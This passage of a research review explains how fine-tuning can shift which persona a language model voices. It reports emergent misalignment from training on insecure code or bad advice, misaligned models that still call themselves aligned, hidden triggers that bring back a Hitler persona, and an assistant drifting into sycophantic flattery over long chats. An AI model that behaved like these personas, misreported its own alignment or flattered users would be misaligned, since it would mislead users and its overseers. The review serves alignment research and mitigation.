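| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The first three models labelled 88% to 99% of their most harmful answers as their own. The insecure-code model labelled only 14% of its most harmful answers as its own, but 97% of its harmless ones. The models trained on security and legal advice followed the same pattern.

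A deceptive speaker might cause harm and deny it, so the reweighting account can explain both groups. But it didn't predict which data would lead to which kind of speaker, and the medical and legal sets both contain bad professional advice. Alternatively, "I am an aligned AI" may be a stock answer that some training doesn't change. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers about themselves mostly describe assistants in general. Weckauff and colleagues report preliminary evidence that activations encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment along nearly perpendicular directions. If so, training could make a model's behaviour more harmful without changing its self-assessment.

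### Do the personas themselves deteriorate?

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also degrades the representations that keep personas apart, an effect they call persona-model collapse. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, ten times per question. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. On a personality questionnaire, the corresponding shares were 30%, 27% and 60%.

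Answers from the same persona also became less stable. Across the four models, a measure of stability fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general. The models performed about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed a simple rating instruction perfectly, so the changes aren't due to a broad loss of ability.

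The differences between the personas' average answers grew by 70% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, whereas they should have shrunk if the personas were merging. The personas seem to have become cruder without becoming the same. The internal evidence is also modest. In the last layer of Qwen3, activations for different personas varied along 10.5% fewer effective dimensions than before fine-tuning. Averaged over all layers, the difference between insecure and secure training was only about half a percentage point, and each condition had a single training run.

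When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness low. But most of the models trained on insecure code rated both highly when they answered as themselves. This weighs against the idea that the training simply switches the default speaker to a villain.

The table compares what the three accounts predict.

| Result | Weight shifts toward likely speakers | A habit spreads to similar prompts | Personas deteriorate |
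|---|---|---|---|
| Correct health advice reverses most of the harm from insecure code | Expected | Possible if the prompts are similar enough | Hard to explain if the damage is deep |
| Obviously wrong advice leads to more satire | Expected | Possible | Not expected |
| Harm declines with distance from the training data | Only if the speaker depends on context | Expected | No clear prediction |
| Harmful models call themselves aligned | Only if the speaker is deceptive | Possible | Possible |
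| Role-played answers become more extreme and less stable | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

No single account explains every row, but they can all be partly true. A useful test would be to retrain a misaligned model on 120 good examples and repeat the questionnaires. If the misalignment disappeared but the personas stayed crude, the model must have undergone two separate changes.

### A different character or a different author?

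In the levels described earlier, an author can write a character's false beliefs without sharing them. Fine-tuning might change only the character, or the author as well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests for this difference with linear truth probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. The researchers set the average score for false statements to 0 and for true ones to 1, then measured how far fine-tuning moved the scores of false claims.

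For the historical personas, the claims were things the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an ether. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on each figure's answers. Character training went further. It first taught the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the figure's worldview, then trained it on the figure's reflections about itself. The emergently misaligned model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researchers also challenged each model on its false claims, as they had with the historical figures, and separately asked questions whose answers depended on those claims. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

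| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned as if it were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

System prompts and biographical facts in the context also changed what the model said much more than how the probe scored it. Under these methods and persona fine-tuning, the model looks like an unchanged author voicing a character. Under emergent misalignment, it looks more like a changed author, since no named character explains the false claims. Character training lies between the two. It raised the rate at which the model denied modern facts by 37.5 percentage points.

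The amount of training doesn't fully explain the difference. Another Llama model, trained on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace to match the number of medical examples, stood by its false claims 3% of the time, compared with 46% for a misaligned model trained the same way.

But the three truth scores are not fully comparable. The 0.28 is an average for the two most affected of 13 categories, which are denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average over all 13 is 0.11. The 0.12 for character training comes from a different layer and measures how much more the scores rose for claims the figure believed than for similar claims the figure rejected. In the layer used for the misaligned model, this difference is 0.20.

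These scores come from probes retrained on each fine-tuned model. With the original model's probe, the rise for atrocity denial under emergent misalignment is 0.48 instead of 0.29, and the figure for character training drops from 0.20 to 0.04. Most of this drop seems to come from the probe's calibration.

The prompts could also explain part of the contrast. The historical personas had a system prompt that named the figure, whereas the bad medical advice came from the Assistant. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of training under a distinctive prompt tend to appear only under that prompt, whatever the replies contain. Researchers could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the content by training models on Darwin's answers without a system prompt, and on bad medical advice under a prompt that names a fictional quack. If the prompt is the cause, Darwin's mistakes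 should affect the author, but the quack's should not.

A truth probe may also measure something other than belief, such as how plausible or likely a statement sounds. Some of the test claims are opinions, including praise for Hitler as a visionary leader, so a higher score might reflect approval. The original probe did no better than chance in Llama's layers 24 to 30 when the statements were in chat format, which makes results from layer 30 less reliable, including the 0.12 for character training.

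The behavioural test has a similar problem, because training on confident but wrong medical answers may have taught the misaligned models to stand by any false statement. They defended false claims at high rates in every category, even obvious errors about geography. When challenged, the persona models were somewhat more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores, with a correlation of 0.21. The misaligned model showed no such relationship within categories, perhaps because its scores varied too little there.

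## Choosing where to intervene

A developer whose model expresses the wrong speaker can retrain it on better examples, but the hierarchical model suggests several other interventions. The developer can change the population that speakers come from, the default speaker, or what a training example implies about that speaker. Without changing the weights, they can also change the text in the context or the activations that represent the model's current guess about who is speaking.

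| What changes | Tools | Cost | How long it lasts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The population | Documents about well-behaved AI; labels for source or quality | Very high from scratch, moderate at the end of pretraining | In the weights, until later training overrides it | A little contrary fine-tuning data outweighs it; labels can weaken inference from unlabelled text |
| The default speaker | Character training; retraining on good examples | Moderate | In the weights | Good behaviour stops where the examples stop |
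| The attribution of training data | Inoculation prompting | Almost nothing if the training is happening anyway | In the weights | Prompts that resemble the training prompt bring the behaviour back |
| The evidence | System prompts; chosen examples | Very low | One conversation | Later text outweighs it |
| The internal state | Persona vectors; limits on activations | Low, but requires access to activations | Only while the developer applies it | The direction captures the wrong trait or affects others |

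### Documents about well-behaved AI

The estimate of how much a new lawyer hedges starts near the average for lawyers. The estimate for a speaker introduced as an AI assistant may likewise start near the average for AI systems in the training text, where many AI systems deceive people or seize power.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this matters by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave either badly or well. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the base models chose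 the misaligned action. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions, but none from the second.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

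The last column gives the better test, because each question in the first set had about 2,800 documents on similar scenarios. In that column, the good examples helped a great deal, more than removing discussion of AI did, and the bad examples did no harm. Tice and colleagues point out that their documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, which a model trained on filtered data has rarely seen.

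Most of the difference remained after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after post-training), so a developer can start from an existing base model. Average scores across seven tests of ability were 2 to 4 points lower. But adding the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, and the results come from having models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well in a long task.

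### How little evidence overrides the prior

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a prior withstands later training. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining, before a model learns to chat. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. One model trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another trained on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship.

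When the two motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the training after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time and the second chose profit 46% of the time.

They describe this as brittleness, but Bayes' rule predicts something similar. The other 8,028 examples are equally likely under either of the dispatcher's possible motives, so they aren't evidence for either. The informative examples all favor the same motive, and if each multiplied its odds by only 1.1, together they would multiply them by about 6 million. The result therefore doesn't show that midtraining left a weak prior, but a developer still can't rely on that prior when the fine-tuning data contain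 consistent mistakes.

It is harder to explain with only two hypotheses why both motives weakened when 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, since the evidence was balanced. A third kind of dispatcher, who sometimes follows the charter and sometimes profit, would fit those data better than one who always follows the same motive.

Asking the models about their motives would not have revealed the change, because the charter model that had switched to profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that hadn't switched.

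### Labels for source and quality

Changing the mix of documents alters which speakers a model expects, while labelling the documents gives the model a variable it would otherwise have to infer. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then used plain text for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7 on ten tests after 160 billion tokens. With ordinary training, the model averaged 55.7 after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7.

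Replacing each domain with a random string worked equally well, so the benefit doesn't depend on what the name means. The label shows which documents belong together. That kind of link was missing when no document connected the gardeners' plant names to their honesty, although a web domain usually has many authors.

The level of detail also matters. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that a detailed quality score let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match a baseline trained on 100 billion, while the same score rounded to three levels made no noticeable difference.

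The labels also let a user choose the source. Gao and colleagues' model produced toxic text less often when the prompt started with Wikipedia's domain. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 with a trivia site's domain and 53.6 with the domain of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

However, a model that always receives the label isn't trained to infer it. When Gao and colleagues left out the final stage of training on plain text, the model's average without labels was only 50.3. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa et al., 2025) studied this problem with artificial grammars. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined the grammar, so there were 32 possible grammars. Half of the training sequences had labels for some or all of the choices, and the rest had none. The table shows how often the models completed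 an unlabelled sequence grammatically.

| Choices labelled in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | Prompt of 10 tokens | Prompt of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Their explanation splits the forecast for a continuation y after a prompt x into two factors, where j is the label:

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) p(j | x).

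Labelled text trains the model on the first factor, how each source continues, but not on the second, inferring the source from the prompt. When the prompt is long, the source is obvious, so the model's predictions depend mainly on the first factor. Linear probes supported this account. After five tokens, they recovered the grammar at about chance level from models trained with three or five labels, but by 50 tokens the gap between these models and the one trained without labels had mostly closed.

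The models' log loss on unlabelled text was almost identical at every position, which is hard to square with the size of the drop, since a model that nearly always writes ungrammatical continuations should also predict grammatical ones badly. The size of the drop may therefore depend on how the researchers chose prompts and generated text. If the effect carries over to natural language, it would matter for chat models, because a user's first message is often short and unlabelled.

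Developers can also label text as harmful. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a warning token at random points in unsafe passages, then steering generation away from continuations where that token is likely. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), introducing such measures midway through pretraining gave the safest results with ordinary sampling, but introducing them at the beginning was best with a search that avoids the warning token.

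### Training the default speaker

Developers can also use character training, which made models defend the beliefs of historical figures, to shape the Assistant directly. They need the resulting character to persist in situations that the training didn't include.

One of Baines and colleagues' experiments is a small test of this. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of their charter's seven rules, and models learned those five perfectly with or without midtraining on the charter. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, but Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents only described those two rules instead of also showing them in action. A written description of a good character therefore seems to need examples, including examples of whatever the developer cares about most.

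The effect of charter midtraining also depends on the training that follows it. In another model, Gemma 4 26B, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

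Retraining on good examples can also repair a default speaker that earlier training has damaged, as retraining on secure programs did for GPT-4o. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether such repairs still hold when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat replies looked aligned on standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good replies reduced the rate under the same prompt to 0.41%. Prompts that look innocuous can also trigger misalignment. After training on recipes, a fifth of which were poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about making money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question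 specified the maritime industry.

### Explaining away a bad example

Developers can't always remove bad examples, because they may miss some or need the skills the examples teach. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction explains away the examples' apparent malice, so the model has less reason to change its default speaker.

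Explaining away happens when two causes could produce the same observation, and learning that one is present makes the other less probable. In the table's invented example, the prior probability that the Assistant is malicious is 0.01.

| | No instruction | Instruction to be malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a benign Assistant writes flawed code | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Probability that a malicious Assistant writes it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
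| Likelihood ratio | 50 | 1.25 |
| Probability of malice after one flawed program | 0.34 | 0.012 |
| Probability of malice after three | 0.999 | 0.019 |

The toy model of fine-tuning gives the same result. The instruction reduces its gradient for the malicious speaker from 0.326 to 0.0025, making the push toward that speaker about 130 times weaker.

But 21 independent examples with a ratio of 1.25 would still bring the odds to even, and fine-tuning sets contain thousands of examples. For the argument to hold over a whole training run, the benign Assistant must become almost as likely as the malicious one to write the flawed code when told to. A strong instruction can remove much of the difference from the start, and training can remove the rest by teaching the benign Assistant to comply.

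This would explain why the wording matters. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that instructions that elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts fail to elicit the behaviour, possibly because the model refuses. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than asking for the behaviour more directly.

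In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering other questions in English. They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and on odd tastes in art and music. This instruction nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For example, the one trained on insecure code kept writing it without the instruction. An irrelevant instruction didn't help, and neither did one that discussed writing code but didn't mention errors.

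In another experiment, a model first learned that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction about Spanish, which suggests that the effect depends on the behaviour the model expects from the named speaker. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

### When the instruction becomes a trigger

The model also learns from the instruction when the bad behaviour is appropriate. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on biographical answers that fit Hitler, in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when a question used that format. They then trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs when there was no system prompt. But the persona appeared almost every time the instruction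 was present, and quite often when the prompt contained the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

If the model learns to associate the bad behaviour with prompts that resemble the training prompts, an opposite instruction should bring the persona back. Explaining away doesn't predict this. The learned association also fits the evidence that emergent misalignment is stronger on prompts closer to the training data. The results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different instruction, the persona appeared only under near-copies of that instruction.

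Training the model on its own answers reduced the problem in a different test, in which GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions with obvious lies. After training on its own lies, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction and never under a harmless variant or an opposite instruction. After training on another model's lies, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the original instruction. This matters because, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning, which they presume also uses the model's own outputs. Inoculating only part of the data may help too, since *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports narrower triggers from a selective version of the method.

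O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental triggers by using a new token that ordinary prompts would never contain. A new token can't explain anything until the model learns what it means, so they gave it a meaning with 300 million tokens of documents. These documents describe AI systems that may misbehave in a special research context, marked by the token, and behave normally elsewhere. They then trained a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in that context.

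Outside that context, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompt but had not read the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model also kept harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German. But the benefit did not reliably appear in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar in meaning to the training prompt brought back some of the misalignment even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting is the better choice for now, because it is cheaper, did better on risky advice, and did about as well on broader misalignment.

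### Choosing evidence for the context

A developer who can't retrain the model can still change the context. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, give an early method for choosing examples with Bayes' rule. To make a persona φ more probable, one should choose the statements x with the highest value of

log p(x | φ) − log p(x).

The second term is needed because a statement typical of the persona can also be typical of everyone else. Suppose the persona would make one statement with probability 0.10 and the original model would make it with probability 0.08. For a second statement, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001. The persona is five times as likely to make the first statement as the second, but the first multiplies the odds in favor of the persona by only about 1.25, while the second multiplies them by about 20.

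Choi and Li estimate p(x | φ) by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the model on the persona's statements. They then give the original model the three highest-scoring statements. The table shows how often Llama-2's agreement or disagreement with new statements matched the persona's, averaged over 99 personas.

| What the context contained | Success |
|---|---|
| No information about the persona | 65.5% |
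| An instruction to have the named persona | 53.9% |
| The same instruction plus a one-sentence description | 74.9% |
| Three statements most probable under the persona | 71.8% |
| Three random statements by the persona | 79.7% |
| Three statements most similar to the question | 84.6% |
| Three statements chosen by likelihood ratio | 88.1% |

The statements most probable under the persona did worse than random ones, as expected from the argument for the second term. But the method scores each statement separately, so the three it selects may all provide the same evidence. Using this method to improve the original model's prompt also requires fine-tuning a copy of the model, and a developer who can do that might prefer to use the copy.

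### What a prompt can and cannot reach

A prompt can change behaviour by making a different speaker more probable or by changing what the same speaker does. An identity in Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, separates the two. Let μ(s, z) be the average score of the replies that speaker s would give after prompt z, where the score might be 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. The expected score is

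J(z) = Σₛ μ(s, z) p(s | z).

Suppose a prompt leaves a probability of 0.90 on an Assistant who answers a dangerous request safely 98% of the time, and 0.10 on a reckless friend who does so 20% of the time. The expected score is 0.902. A prompt that reduces the friend's probability to 0.01 raises the score to 0.972. Reweighting alone can never raise it above 0.98, the Assistant's own rate. To go further, the prompt has to change μ, for example by explaining why the request is dangerous. If even a well-informed Assistant would answer badly, the developer has to change the weights or activations.

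Intervening on the posterior factor with a prompt can't raise the probability of a speaker whose prior is zero. It also can't change the odds between speakers who would be equally likely to write that prompt, as may be true of an honest Assistant and one that behaves well only when observed.

Baker and colleagues use the identity to search for prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour, which could help testers find bad behaviour before users do. Their method samples possible latents from the model once, scores them, and then looks for a prompt that makes the high-scoring ones probable, without running the network again. They have tested it only on two toy sequence models, one in which every symbol comes from the same hidden distribution and one in which each symbol depends on the one before. The results were mixed compared with a standard method of prompt search.

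The identity is exact only for an ideal predictor, and nobody can list the speakers in a chat model or calculate their probabilities. It still helps developers diagnose failures, because they can ask whether a failure comes from the wrong speaker or from the right speaker making a bad decision.

### Directions inside the network

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues find vectors in a model's activations for traits such as malice, flattery and making up facts. To compute each vector, they take the average activations over replies where the model was prompted to show the trait and subtract the average over replies where it was prompted to avoid it. A developer can monitor the activations along this vector during a conversation, or subtract the vector from them to suppress the trait.

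A developer can also use the vectors during fine-tuning, in a way that resembles inoculation. Adding the malice vector while the model trains on bad examples supplies the trait from outside, so training shifts the weights less toward malice. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends. In the reported experiments, this preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector after training. The developer can also use the vectors before training to identify examples that are likely to shift a trait.

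A persona vector measures one trait, whereas the Assistant Axis measures how far the model has moved from its default speaker. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) recorded activations from open models while the models played several hundred characters. The axis runs from the average activation for these characters to the average for the ordinary Assistant, and drift is a fall in a reply's position along it. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted when the user was emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would lie on the axis.

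To limit drift, they set a minimum position τ. If v is a vector of length one pointing toward the Assistant, and h is the activation, they replace h with

h + max(0, τ − h · v) v.

If τ is 2, an activation of −1 is raised to 2, while an activation of 5 is unchanged. This limit acts only when the model has drifted, whereas ordinary steering always adds the same amount. In tests, the limit roughly halved the rate of harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to elicit them, with little effect on scores in tests of ability.

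The axis measures how far the model is from the Assistant, but not which speaker it is moving toward, so a harmless pirate and a manipulative friend could have the same position. An Assistant that gradually becomes more flattering might barely move along the axis, so a developer worried about flattery should monitor the flattery vector too. A strict limit on movement along the axis could also spoil fiction the user requested.

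### A support assistant that changes character

Suppose a company runs a support assistant on an open model. The assistant is kind and careful at first, but after thirty or forty turns with a distressed user it begins to write as a devoted friend, agree with every plan and describe feelings of its own. The company should start by replaying recorded conversations, changing one thing each time.

| Change to the replay | If the assistant recovers, the likely cause is |
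|---|---|
| Replace the conversation with neutral text of the same length | The content of the conversation, not its length |
| Keep the user's messages but rewrite the assistant's earlier replies in its normal character | The assistant's own replies, which have become evidence for the friend |
| Repeat the system prompt just before the last message | Instructions that have lost influence over a long context |
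| Use the version of the model from before its last fine-tuning | The fine-tuning data |

It should also record the activations just before each reply, without asking the model who it is, because the question would change them. Suppose the first two changes restore the assistant, repeating the system prompt helps a little, the older model drifts just as badly, and the position on the Assistant Axis falls steadily from about the fifteenth turn. These results would point to evidence accumulating in the context, much of it from the assistant itself.

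The easiest remedy is to repeat the instructions every ten turns, with a few example replies that the friend would be unlikely to write, such as a warm reply that disagrees with the user's plan. Examples that are only sympathetic would help little, since the friend would write those too.

A reminder may only postpone the change. In the earlier example, the prior log odds were −6.9 and the persona reached even odds after 25 examples. If each turn counts as one example, a reminder that lowers the log odds by 3 would delay that point to turn 51, and one that lowers them by 5 would delay it to turn 74. If conversations often last a hundred turns, starting a new context with a short summary would be better because it removes the evidence. The summary needs to keep the facts the user has given, and someone other than the friend has to write it, or it will carry the friend's voice into the new context.

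To check the result, the company should run several hundred new long conversations and compare early replies with late ones. If none of 300 conversations shows the change, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The reviewers should also confirm that the assistant is still kind to distressed users, because an assistant that has become cold would pass a test for the friend alone.

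If too many conversations still go wrong, the company can keep activations along the Assistant Axis from falling below a minimum set from ordinary conversations. Because this limit fixes the lowest possible position on the axis, the company can no longer use position to check whether the intervention worked. Reviewers have to judge the replies instead. The company should also repeat its ability tests and try some role-play that users might legitimately want.

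Retraining makes sense if the drift continues or the company can't modify activations in its product. The training data should include late turns from long, emotional conversations in which the assistant stays in character, because training on short examples may not prevent drift in long conversations. Changing the pretraining data would be hard to justify for a single unwanted speaker.

If the new data contain some of the friend's replies and the company can't remove them, it can inoculate them with an instruction such as "You are a devoted friend who agrees with everything". After training, it should test the model with no system prompt, then with prompts that resemble the instruction or contradict it, such as "You are an honest friend who often disagrees". If the model behaves like the devoted friend under any of these prompts, the company should find a way to filter out those replies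 and train again.
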